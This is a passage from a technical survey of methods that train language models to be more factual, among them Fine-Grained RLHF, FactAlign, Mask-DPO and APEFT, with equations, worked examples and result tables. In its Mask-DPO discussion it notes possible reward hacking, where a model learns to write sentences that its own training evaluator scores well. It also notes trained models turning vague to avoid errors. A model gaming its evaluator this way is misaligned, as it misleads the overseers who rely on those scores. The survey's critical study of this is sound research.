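| Qwen2.5-7B | Claim | 66.8% | 52.3% | 59% | 17.5 / 15.5 |

Attaching rewards to smaller units of text gave higher average precision for both models. FactTune with DPO, trained on Llama as a baseline, averaged 64.5%. The biography gains are harder to interpret because refusals don't count towards precision. Llama refused 21% of biographies with claim-level rewards and 8% with sentence-level rewards, so it may have skipped more of the obscure people. Refusals can't explain the gains on HotpotQA, where Llama answered nearly every question. Precision there rose from 66.8% with whole-answer rewards to 69.8% with sentence-level rewards and 71.4% with claim-level rewards, though the test had only 256 questions.

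The choice of evaluator affected detail more than precision. When a fixed Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's claims, biographies shrank to 6.8 correct claims, though precision rose to 57.1%. When Llama judged its own claims, biographies had 17.3 correct ones. Wen and colleagues warn that a model that judges itself could approve its own errors. The retrieved passages limit this risk, and the gains also appeared under a different evaluator. But using a frozen copy of the original Llama as the judge worked almost as well (67.5% on average), so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the judge changing with the model.

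### Incentives to write more or less

Because Fine-Grained RLHF sums rewards over sentences, an extra sentence with probability p of passing the factuality check adds 0.5(2p − 1) to the factuality reward on average, which encourages the model to add any sentence that is more likely than not to pass. The relevance reward counteracts this incentive. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens or words (they don't specify the unit), and the model copied large parts of the passages. Lowering the relevance reward's weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened answers from 75 to 110 and raised the share of error-free sentences from 76% to 86%. The longer answers were more accurate because the model could copy from the passages, which a model writing from memory can't do.

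RLFH's penalties have the opposite effect, but its logarithm favours short sentences. With Llama's settings, adding the year of Varga's doctorate to a sentence that already names Vienna raises the expected reward if the year is at least 71% likely to be right. If the year gets its own sentence, the threshold drops to 57%. With Qwen's settings the thresholds are 56% and 40%, yet Qwen became the more cautious model. These thresholds leave out the KL penalty, which was weaker for Qwen, and evidently don't predict behaviour well on their own.

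### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A biography that wrongly calls Varga a chemist may go on to describe her work on polymers. The second error follows from the first, but a per-sentence reward penalizes both equally. Such chains were common in ANAH's English data. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) turned hallucinated reasoning steps from small models into new questions and found that the models often answered these incorrectly too.

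PPO handles this partly through λ, which passes some of the later penalty back to the sentence that started the chain. But it can't distinguish an earlier error from a sentence that didn't contribute to the later ones, such as "botanist from Graz", which received part of the penalty in the worked example. A smaller λ reduces the penalty passed back to such sentences, but also reduces it for the error that started the chain.

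### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two later experiments support applying the same signal to individual sentences, although both tested reasoning and short answers. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, check each sentence of a model's reasoning against Wikipedia. Their method, FSPO, takes GRPO's advantage for the whole answer and flips its sign for any sentence whose verdict conflicts with it, so a supported sentence in a poor answer is still encouraged. FSPO outperformed a version of GRPO that averaged the same verdicts into one reward, both on mathematics and on a test of recognizing hallucinated answers.

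Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, reward each sentence according to how often its subject and object occur near each other in Wikipedia. Averaging these rewards into one score per answer lowered accuracy on all five of their question sets. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 59.6% without the Wikipedia signal, 63.5% with averaged rewards and 66.2% with sentence rewards, so adding the signal helped more than attaching it to individual sentences. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 40.5%, 41.7% and 46.8%, and attaching the signal to sentences helped more. Each figure comes from one training run of one small model. Fan and colleagues also retrained four models with RLFH for short factual questions, which it wasn't designed for, and three became less accurate.

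The results are less favourable in *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests answers based on supplied documents. The score below is the share of answers without hallucinations multiplied by their informativeness relative to the untrained model. ConFiQA uses documents with counterfactual information, RAGTruth covers varied tasks, and FinLLM-Eval covers finance. All results are for Qwen3-8B.

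| Training signal | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.2 | 40.4 | 34.6 |
| One reward per answer: share of correct claims | 90.0 | 67.9 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 92.2 | 62.1 | 48.7 |
| Penalties on hallucinated tokens only | 84.2 | 55.0 | 28.2 |
| Penalties plus a fixed +1 on supported tokens | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| BALTO: penalties plus balanced rewards | 93.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

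Penalties alone made answers less informative, while fixed positive rewards, which imitate part of RLFH's design, left many more hallucinations. Both did worse than one well-chosen reward for the whole answer. BALTO instead makes the rewards and penalties within an answer sum to zero. If an answer has one wrong token, "1931", and 20 supported tokens, the wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.05, so adding true but trivial claims brings no extra reward. An answer without errors gets no signal. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, BALTO still beat the other training methods, but on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval it scored below the untrained model because its answers lost so much information.

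Placing rewards precisely also makes the evaluator's false alarms harmful. When Li and colleagues relabelled 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, BALTO's score on FinLLM-Eval fell from 53.6 to 33.2. Leaving 20% of the hallucinated tokens unpunished lowered it only to 48.7. VeriScore therefore does more damage when it rejects true claims it couldn't confirm than when it accepts false ones.

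## FactAlign and Mask-DPO: sentence-level labels inside the preference loss

Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH both rely on PPO, which needs a value model and newly generated answers throughout training. FactAlign and Mask-DPO instead use sentence-level factuality labels in the simpler losses of preference training. Each lowered the share of false statements in its own experiments, but FactAlign made answers longer and Mask-DPO made them shorter.

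### KTO: learning without pairs

DPO needs pairs, and a sentence in one biography usually has no counterpart in another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

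$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

where ρ(y) is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The weights λ_D and λ_U are usually 1, and λ_y is whichever of them applies. The reference point z_0 is the KL divergence between the two models. Training pushes the log-ratios of good answers above z_0 and those of bad answers below it. If the model makes all its good answers more likely in a crude way, z_0 rises too and the loss hardly improves. Computing z_0 exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh's group estimates it by matching each question in a batch with the answer to a different question and averaging the log-ratios.

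Wrong labels also affect KTO differently. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels, even when the labels are wrong. In KTO, an example's weight is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the sigmoid of β(ρ − z_0). This product is 0.25 at the start of training and only 0.018 once β(ρ − z_0) reaches −4. An answer wrongly labelled good therefore loses influence if it is very unlikely under the policy, but so does a correctly labelled answer that is hard to learn.

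In tests of general answer quality, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still did so with Llama-7B after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight. *MR-Align* (2025), a later factuality method for reasoning models, also builds on KTO and cites this robustness to unbalanced labels.

### FactAlign's threshold and sentence term

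*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, October 2024) labels a whole answer good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. The recall term in F1@100 rises until an answer has 100 supported claims, so the label favours long answers. An answer with 64 supported claims out of 80 has a precision of 0.80, a recall term of 0.64 and an F1@100 of 0.71, so it is labelled bad. An answer with 84 supported claims out of 120 has a precision of only 0.70, but its recall term is 0.84 and its F1@100 is 0.76, so it is labelled good, even though it contains 36 unsupported claims and the first answer contains 16.

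A second loss, fKTO, applies KTO to single sentences. It treats the question and all the preceding sentences as the prompt and the next sentence s_i as the answer:

$$L=L_{\text{KTO}}+\lambda L_{\text{fKTO}},\qquad L_{\text{fKTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\lambda_i-v(x\,s_{1\ldots i-1},\,s_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here N is the number of sentences, λ_i is the weight for the label of sentence i, and λ, which Huang and Chen set to 2, is the weight of the sentence term. A sentence counts as good only if the evaluator labels every claim in it as supported.

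The two terms have opposite effects on a false sentence in a good answer. At the start of training, the first term raises the sentence's log-probability with weight β/4, and the second lowers it with weight λβ_f/(4N). With the published settings (β = 0.1 and β_f = 0.5), these weights are 0.025 and 0.25/N. In a four-sentence biography, the second weight is 0.0625, so training initially makes the false sentence less likely. In an answer of more than ten sentences, the first weight is larger, so training initially makes the false sentence more likely, though less so than the true sentences around it. Most good answers are probably that long, since an F1@100 above 0.75 requires more than 60 claims.

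To build the training data, Huang and Chen had GPT-4 Turbo write 30 questions on each of LongFact's 38 topics. They labelled answers from the model being trained using a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google, then mixed these answers with general preference data from UltraFeedback. They trained for three rounds, writing new questions and sampling new answers from the current model before each round.

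### FactAlign's gains in volume and precision

The table shows results on LongFact, with an instruction added to the prompts to give as many details as possible. MT-Bench is a general test of helpfulness in which GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B after SFT | 61.7 | 77.4% | 66.8 | 4.41 |
| with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135.1 | 5.70 |
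| Phi3-Mini | 66.9 | 74.4% | 81.5 | 6.58 |
| with FactAlign | 82.3 | 78.3% | 106.7 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 71.9% | 121.5 | 7.38 |
| with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 132.6 | 7.44 |

Gemma gained almost 25 points mainly because its answers doubled in length. Precision rose by two points, so the number of unsupported claims per answer grew from about 15 to 28. Llama-3-8B already wrote long answers, and the method reduced its unsupported claims from about 34 to 29 per answer. Llama's FActScore precision on biographies rose from 55.0% to 62.8%, again with slightly more claims.

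Huang and Chen also trained Gemma with parts of the method removed. Every row except the first and last shows a single round of preference training.

| Training of Gemma-2B | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| General preference data only | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| Factuality data only | 61.3 | 65.7% |
| Both kinds of data, without the sentence term | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| Both kinds of data, with the sentence term | 77.1 | 78.4% |
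| The same, for three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6% |

Without the sentence term, training raised F1@100 but left precision four points below the SFT model's. Adding the term raised precision by five points. The whole-answer labels therefore seem to make the model write more, while the sentence labels keep the added text accurate. However, the sentence term sometimes made training unstable. Training on factuality data alone led to overfitting and repetitive answers.

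To test the effect of distribution shift, Huang and Chen used factuality data from only 19 of the 38 topics. Compared with training on general preference data alone, F1@100 rose by 7.0 points on those topics and by 4.0 on the other 19, so more than half of the gain carried over. All the questions were still of one type, each asking about a specific object.

Amatya and colleagues tested the released Llama-3-8B version of FactAlign on 190 newly generated LongFact questions. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the original paper, but precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the published gain. Answers stayed at about 46 claims, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. Because the answers didn't get longer, this result is better evidence for the method than Gemma's larger F1 gain.

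Their own retraining was less successful. When they trained Gemma-2B without the general preference data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, consistent with the original finding that factuality data alone doesn't help. When they applied FactAlign to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored it with VeriScore, precision fell from 35.1% to 34.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 59.8% on varied factual instructions, but neither change was statistically significant.

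### Deriving Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues kept DPO's pairs and changed which sentences count in the loss. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its sentences, and each sentence is either true or false. The difference that DPO increases, between the preferred answer y_w and the dispreferred answer y_l, therefore splits into four sums:

$$\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)=\Big[\sum_{\text{true in }y_w}\rho(s)-\sum_{\text{false in }y_l}\rho(s)\Big]+\Big[\sum_{\text{false in }y_w}\rho(s)-\sum_{\text{true in }y_l}\rho(s)\Big]$$

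where ρ(s) is the log-ratio of one sentence given the question and the sentences before it. Increasing the first bracket makes true sentences more likely and false ones less likely. Increasing the second does the opposite. Mask-DPO deletes the second bracket:

$$L_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\text{true in }y_w}\rho(s)-\beta\sum_{\text{false in }y_l}\rho(s)\Big)\Big]$$

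DPO works because the log-ratio of a whole answer expresses that answer's reward. Mask-DPO sums over only selected sentences, and this sum has no such interpretation. Mask-DPO is therefore a practical modification of DPO that no longer optimizes the RLHF objective exactly.

Gu and colleagues build the pairs by having the model write 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions (three questions on each of 2,682 topics). ANAH-v2 judges every sentence, and the answers to each question with the highest and lowest shares of sound sentences form a pair. A pair is discarded if the preferred answer has no sound sentence or the dispreferred answer has no hallucinated one. Sentences that state no checkable fact count as sound, so padding an answer with them would raise its score.

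### Four sentences on each side

In this example, the preferred answer is the four-sentence biography of Ilse Varga, and the dispreferred answer is a weaker four-sentence biography of her. Some DPO training has already changed the log-ratios as shown here.

| Answer | Sentence | Verdict | Log-ratio | Effect of DPO | Effect of Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | She was a botanist from Graz | true | +0.3 | encourages | encourages |
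| Preferred | She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931 | false | +0.4 | encourages | none |
| Preferred | She catalogued the mosses of the eastern Alps | true | +0.2 | encourages | encourages |
| Preferred | She died in Paris | false | +0.3 | encourages | none |
| Dispreferred | She was a chemist | false | −0.2 | discourages | discourages |
| Dispreferred | She catalogued the mosses of the eastern Alps | true | −0.5 | discourages | none |
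| Dispreferred | She taught in Munich | false | −0.1 | discourages | discourages |
| Dispreferred | She won a Nobel Prize | false | −0.2 | discourages | discourages |

For DPO, the log-ratios are 1.2 for the preferred answer and −1.0 for the dispreferred one, a gap of 2.2. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.22) = 0.589. But 1.2 of that gap comes from sentences whose probabilities moved in the wrong direction. Mask-DPO counts only 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1.0, so its loss is 0.644. Its next update pushes each of the five remaining sentences slightly harder than DPO would (0.048 against 0.045, in units of loss per unit of log-probability) and does not directly push the other three.

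The mask doesn't correct errors in the preferred answer. "She died in Paris" gets neither a reward nor a penalty, whereas FactAlign's sentence term would label it bad. The mask also removes the whole sentence about the doctorate from the loss, including the correct city. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but they knew of no annotator that could supply them.

Masked sentences also stay in the context when the model learns later sentences, so the model learns to write about mosses after stating a false year. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which concerns models that describe images, criticizes Mask-DPO on this point. In its experiments, the choice of context strongly affected the result even though the loss ignored that context.

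### Results under two evaluators

The in-domain test uses the same 177 questions as the sampling experiment in the FLAME section, and all trained models again start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ANAH-v2 column gives shares of sentences, and the FActScore column gives shares of claims.

| Model | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% |
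| DPO on the same pairs, without the mask | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 53.44% | 21.92% |

ANAH-v2 and FActScore rank the models in the same order but give very different estimates of the improvement. Mask-DPO cut the share of bad sentences from 51% to 22% as measured by ANAH-v2, but cut the share of unsupported claims only from 81% to 74% as measured by FActScore. Some difference is normal because ANAH-v2 counts sentences and FActScore counts claims. But ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs, so the model may have learned to write sentences that ANAH-v2 in particular scores well.

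FActScore is not reliable either. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's verdicts matched theirs on only 70% of the claims, mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, while SAFE's matched on 84%. Some of the claims that FActScore still rejects after Mask-DPO are therefore probably true. The Mask-DPO experiment supports a real improvement, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

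The mask accounts for about a third of the gain under either evaluator (9.1 of 28.3 points by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 of 6.1 by FActScore). Plain DPO reduced the number of sound sentences from 461 to 447, while Mask-DPO raised it to 548, as one would expect if plain DPO penalized true sentences in dispreferred answers. Three other DPO variants, none of which used the sentence verdicts, scored between 58% and 71% by ANAH-v2.

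A comparison with a random mask would have strengthened this evidence. Masking changes both which text the model trains on and how much, and preference training can help for reasons unrelated to its labels. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO improved a model on mathematics problems even when every preferred answer was wrong and every dispreferred one was right. Correctly ordered pairs worked best, but the best and worst combinations of right and wrong answers differed by only 1.1 points.

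The evaluator used to build the preference pairs mattered about as much as the mask. FactTune and the unmasked run both use DPO, and Gu and colleagues identify the main difference as the evaluator, which was FActScore for FactTune and ANAH-v2 for the unmasked run. The model trained on the ANAH-v2 pairs was better even when scored with FActScore. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) objects to the resources that Mask-DPO's detailed labels require. It proposes a method that uses a single true-or-false label per answer and reverses pairs whose order contradicts the labels.

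Effects on other abilities were mixed. Accuracy fell by five points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by one or two points on two programming tests. Accuracy rose by five points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by one point on simpler arithmetic problems.

### How much comes from saying less

Biographies were out-of-domain for Mask-DPO, and there FActScore was the only judge.

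| Model | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 30.29% | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| FactTune | 37.97% | 15.93 | 23.97 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.39% | 12.16 | 15.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 40.47% | 23.58 | 31.59 |

(The precision figures differ from the ratios of the average counts, presumably because they average over answers.)

Mask-DPO nearly matches the much larger model's precision, but with about half as many correct claims. It shortened Llama's average biography by 43%, from 48.4 claims to 27.4. Removing those 21 claims at random would have left 9.5 correct and 17.9 incorrect claims, whereas Mask-DPO's biographies have 12.2 correct and 15.2 incorrect. Random shortening would have removed 13.7 of the 16.3 errors that Mask-DPO removed, so most of the drop in errors comes from writing less. But random shortening would have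 left precision unchanged, so the gain in precision must come from leaving out a larger share of the incorrect claims than of the correct ones.

A model can leave out the claims it is most likely to get wrong without learning anything about them, because short answers tend to contain what it knows best. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, with no additional training, for biographies of different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500, so the short biographies had a little over half the error rate of the long ones. Precision fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it knew well. Falsifying the first sentence of each biography hardly changed the precision of the rest, so early errors did little to cause the drop.

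Llama-3.1-8B might respond differently, since it makes far more errors than GPT-4o. One test would be to ask Llama without Mask-DPO training for biographies with about 27 claims and compare their precision with Mask-DPO's. Gu and colleagues did not run this test, so their results don't show how much of the nine-point gain a simple instruction would have achieved.

On biographies, Mask-DPO's advantage over FactTune is small and depends on how much detail the reader wants. Mask-DPO's precision is 1.4 points higher, but FactTune's biographies have almost four more correct claims. At K = 20, F1@K calculated from the average counts is 53 for FactTune, 51 for Mask-DPO and 49 for the untrained model. At K = 12, Mask-DPO leads FactTune by 61 to 57, because both methods average at least 12 correct claims and only precision separates them.

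The in-domain results are harder to attribute to brevity. ANAH-v2 counts show more sound sentences after training, and FActScore counts show nearly as many correct claims per answer (5.90, down from 5.95). Length also varied between training runs. When Gu and colleagues sampled the training answers at a temperature of 0.75 instead of 0.8, a slight reduction in randomness, the model scored 76.0% and wrote 733 sound sentences instead of 548. Mask-DPO can evidently reach about the same precision with a third more sound sentences, and nothing in its loss controls how many the model writes.

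A model can also avoid errors by being vague. In one test, Llama was asked what a hei-tiki (a Māori neck pendant) is. Before Mask-DPO training, it described the greenstone the pendant is made of, said that women traditionally wore it, and mentioned its link to ancestry. After training, it called the hei-tiki a carved pendant of great cultural importance whose exact purpose "is not well-documented", but the reference document describes it as a fertility symbol and gives two theories about its meaning.

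### More topics or more questions per topic

Gu and colleagues then asked what kind of training data improves answers on new topics. They reduced the data either by dropping topics or by keeping all the topics and asking fewer questions about each.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
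| 8,046 (all) | 77.53% | 77.53% |

With equal amounts of data, covering more topics gave better results, by 4.0 points for the smallest set and 1.5 for the middle one. Neither adding topics nor adding questions per topic showed clear signs of levelling off. For anyone paying for evaluator calls, a first question about a new topic is plausibly more useful than a third question about an old one.

### The knowledge-graph hypothesis

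To explain why training on some topics helps with others, Gu and colleagues propose that each model organizes its knowledge as a graph with topics as nodes. The model hallucinates when it drifts from one topic to facts about a neighbouring one. The closer two topics are, the likelier the confusion:

$$\frac{1}{D(\phi(u),\phi(v))}\;\propto\;P\big(h(x,u\to v)\big)$$

φ(u) and φ(v) are the vectors that represent topics u and v inside the model, and D is the distance between them. P(h(x, u→v)) is the probability that an answer to question x starts with facts about u and mistakenly switches to facts about v. On this account, Llama might write that Varga died in Paris because another Alpine botanist did. Training on Varga would weaken the link between the two botanists, which would also make biographies of the other one more accurate.

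One prediction is that training topics close to the test topics should help most. Gu and colleagues represented each topic by a vector from the model's last hidden layer, assigned each training topic to the closest test topic, and split the training topics into a near and a far group. Llama scored 73.4% when trained on the near group and 68.9% when trained on the far group. When the vectors came from other models, the difference was less than one point, about the same as between two random groups. InternLM2-7B showed the same pattern less strongly, with a difference of 2.4 points using its own vectors and 0.7 to 1.3 points otherwise. They therefore call the graph specific to each model.

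However, proximity explains only a small part of the improvement. The far group raised Llama's score by almost 20 points, about four fifths of the gain from the near group. Some variation was also unrelated to distance. The far group chosen with OpenAI's vectors produced a score of 71.3%, two points higher than the near group chosen with InternLM2's.

In the second test, Gu and colleagues checked whether training changed what the model knows or only which answers it tends to give. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. In earlier work on mathematics, such sampling closed the gap between trained and untrained models, which suggested that training had only made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

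| Answers sampled | Before training | After Mask-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% | 13.1 |

The difference shrinks by more than 40%, yet they conclude that it doesn't gradually disappear and that training has therefore altered the model's internal knowledge. The comparison with mathematics is also weak, because a mathematics problem has a fixed answer, whereas a model describing a hei-tiki can choose what to mention. A model that learned to avoid dates and names would keep its advantage at any number of samples without knowing any more facts.

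In a third analysis, they compared the vectors of topics with those of people, places and other entities in 200 training pairs. After training, entities from preferred answers had moved closer to their topic and entities from dispreferred answers had moved away. The hypothesis predicts this, but training had made these same answers more or less likely, so the finding provides little evidence about topics the model did not train on.

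All the scaling, distance and sampling tests were scored with ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data. Gu and colleagues justify this by its agreement with FActScore in the main experiment, but acknowledge that some reward hacking is possible. The two metrics rank the models in the same order but differ on the size of the gaps between them. Mask-DPO's overall gain was 4.6 times larger under ANAH-v2 than under FActScore. If the same ratio held for the near and far groups, the 4.5-point difference between them would be about one point under FActScore.

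The results fit the graph hypothesis, but they fit a simpler explanation at least as well: the model learns a general habit of omitting or blurring low-confidence details. A habit learned on many topics should transfer better than one learned on a few, and it should transfer best to topics that involve similar kinds of facts. It would also explain the shorter biographies. Checking whether the false claims about a topic are true of neighbouring topics, and whether those confusions become rarer after training, could separate the two explanations. Testing the model with short, direct questions about the same facts before and after training would show whether its recall has improved or whether it only omits or blurs more details.

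## APEFT: single-fact preference pairs and questions unlike the training data

Mask-DPO's out-of-domain test still used prompts for long factual descriptions, but people also ask short questions and questions that contain false assumptions. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models on biographies alone and tested them on three other kinds of question. Precision on open-ended questions rose slightly, but one of the models became much worse at noticing false assumptions. Their remedy, APEFT (Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning), adds preference pairs that each concern a single claim.

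### Five losses and four tests

The training pairs follow FactTune-FS's method, using celebrity biographies that Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote themselves. There were 2,730 pairs for Llama-2 and 2,777 for Llama-3.

Yuan and colleagues trained each model five times, with a different loss each time. Let Δ = ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l) be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred answers, as in DPO.

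| Loss | Formula for one pair | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | |
| RSO | max(0, 1 − γΔ) | stops pushing once the gap reaches 1/γ |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2τ))² | aims for a fixed gap and pulls back beyond it |
| KTO | scores each answer against a reference point | judges the two answers separately |
| CPO | −log σ(β[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]) − log π(y_w) | drops the reference model and also raises the preferred answer directly |

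Here β, γ and τ are constants. The experiment shows whether a result depends on the choice of loss. It is not a fair comparison of the five losses, because KTO and RSO are simplified and all five used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data.

The four tests differ greatly in size:

| Test | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (in-domain) | 44 | a short biography of Robert Duvall |
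| FAVA | 100 | an explanation of the company Hypermarcas |
| False premises | 986 | why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics |
| Short questions | 946 | which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child |

The false-premise questions come from *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which kept only facts that Llama-2 could state when asked directly, changed one detail of each, and put the result into question templates. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 24.3% of 4,004 such questions correctly, although it knew every fact. A model's score on this test can therefore change a lot without any change in its knowledge.

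### Results of training on biographies alone

The first two columns of results show factual precision, and the next two show accuracy.

| Model | Loss | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | No training | 82.11 | 60.37 | 22.99 | 68.09 | 58.39 |
| Llama-2 | DPO | 87.35 | 62.37 | 36.18 | 65.11 | 62.75 |
| Llama-2 | IPO | 85.66 | 64.30 | 37.03 | 64.67 | 62.92 |
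| Llama-2 | KTO | 82.88 | 61.25 | 43.99 | 60.92 | 62.26 |
| Llama-2 | CPO | 89.15 | 62.31 | 34.49 | 67.44 | 63.35 |
| Llama-2 | RSO | 87.63 | 62.18 | 35.76 | 65.08 | 62.66 |
| Llama-3 | No training | 86.37 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 | 78.18 |
| Llama-3 | DPO | 91.94 | 72.32 | 56.01 | 70.21 | 72.62 |
| Llama-3 | IPO | 82.81 | 68.11 | 85.76 | 56.15 | 73.21 |
| Llama-3 | KTO | 86.17 | 69.24 | 65.93 | 73.95 | 73.82 |
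| Llama-3 | CPO | 91.25 | 71.43 | 59.92 | 67.21 | 72.45 |
| Llama-3 | RSO | 89.82 | 70.93 | 47.26 | 70.84 | 69.71 |

With DPO, Llama-3's biography precision rose from 86.37% to 91.94%. The average biography had about two more correct claims and two fewer incorrect ones, so the gain did not come from saying less. But accuracy on false-premise questions fell from 82.91% to 56.01%, meaning the model accepted about 44% of the false premises, up from about 17%.

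Yuan and colleagues conclude that performance on unfamiliar questions improves minimally or falls, by as much as 8.47 points. The 8.47-point drop is in Llama-3's average over all four tests under RSO, which fell from 78.18 to 69.71. That average includes biographies, where performance improved, and obscures a loss of almost 36 points on false premises.

The conclusion fits Llama-3 better than Llama-2. Llama-2 got better at false premises under every loss, by 11 to 21 points, and its four-test average rose each time. FAVA scores rose in nine of the ten runs, though usually by only one to three points. Accuracy on short questions was the only score that fell in all ten.

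With only 44 biographies and 100 FAVA answers, differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The large changes on false-premise questions are unlikely to be chance, even though the templates produce several questions from each fact.

### Under-alignment and over-alignment

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the weak transfer. In under-alignment, training is too superficial to change much about how the model answers unfamiliar questions. In over-alignment, the model picks up accidental features of the training data and changes in unintended ways. For example, it might learn from the biographies to be vague, and then answer a question about Einstein's contributions with empty praise.

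The distinction matters because under-alignment calls for a stronger or clearer factuality signal, while over-alignment calls for training data or a loss with fewer misleading features.

To tell them apart, Yuan and colleagues measured how far training had changed the model's choice of words. The trained model writes an answer. For each token in the answer, the original model receives the same preceding text and ranks all possible next tokens by probability. A token counts as shifted if it ranks lower in the original model's list than in the trained model's. For example, if the trained model writes "She was a botanist" with "botanist" as its first choice, and the original model ranks "chemist" first and "botanist" second, then "botanist" is a shifted token.

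This measure is sensitive because Yuan and colleagues count any drop in rank as a shift. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which introduced the method, counts a token as shifted only if it falls outside the original model's top three.

For Llama-2 trained with DPO, shifted tokens were roughly a third as common in answers to FAVA questions as in biographies. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that under-alignment is the main cause of the weak transfer.

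### The losses that the token counts do not cover

The token counts can help explain why Llama-2's gain of four points on biographies shrank to two on FAVA. They do little to explain the most serious failure, Llama-3's collapse on false-premise questions, because they cover only Llama-2 on biographies and FAVA. Llama-2 improved on both of those tests and on false-premise questions. An appendix repeats the analysis with the other four loss functions, but only for the same model and tests.

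Llama-3's 27-point drop in accuracy on 986 unfamiliar questions also fits the definition of over-alignment better, because accuracy could not have fallen that far if training had hardly changed the model's behaviour on such questions. The behaviour could have changed this much even if few tokens shifted, since one token near the start of an answer can determine whether the model corrects the questioner or accepts the mistake.

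One possible cause is that every training prompt asked for a biography and every preferred answer supplied one. The data never rewarded the model for objecting to a request, so training may have strengthened a habit of providing whatever the question asks for. But the same kind of data made Llama-2 object more often. Its score on false premises rose from 23% to an average of 37% across the losses, while the other model's fell from 83% to an average of 63%, so a single cause would have to explain both changes.

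A better test would be to count the shifted tokens in Llama-3's answers to the false-premise questions, especially where an answer accepts or rejects the premise. Yuan and colleagues did not publish such a count.

### Pairs made from contradictory verdicts

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the problem is under-alignment, which they attribute to labeling whole answers without identifying the claims responsible for each label. APEFT therefore adds preference pairs about single claims in three steps.

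First, ChatGPT splits both biographies in every pair into atomic claims. Next, the model that will be trained judges each claim several times, answering whether it is true or false. The sampling is random enough for its replies to vary. If r is the share of correct replies, the claim falls into one of three groups:

- unknown, if r = 0
- potentially known, if 0 < r < 1
- known, if r = 1

Finally, APEFT keeps the potentially known claims and turns the contradictory replies into preference pairs, with the correct reply preferred.

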